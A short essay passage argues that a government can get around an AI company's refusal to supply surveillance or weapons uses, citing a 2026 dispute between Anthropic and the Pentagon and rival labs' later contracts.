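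But a government can get around this kind of refusal more easily than a mutiny. In 2026 Anthropic quarrelled with the Pentagon over the use of its AI for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind then signed Pentagon contracts without the limits Anthropic had demanded, although some of their employees resigned. A ruler who has money and a willing supplier can buy finished weapons from abroad without the consent of engineers at home.
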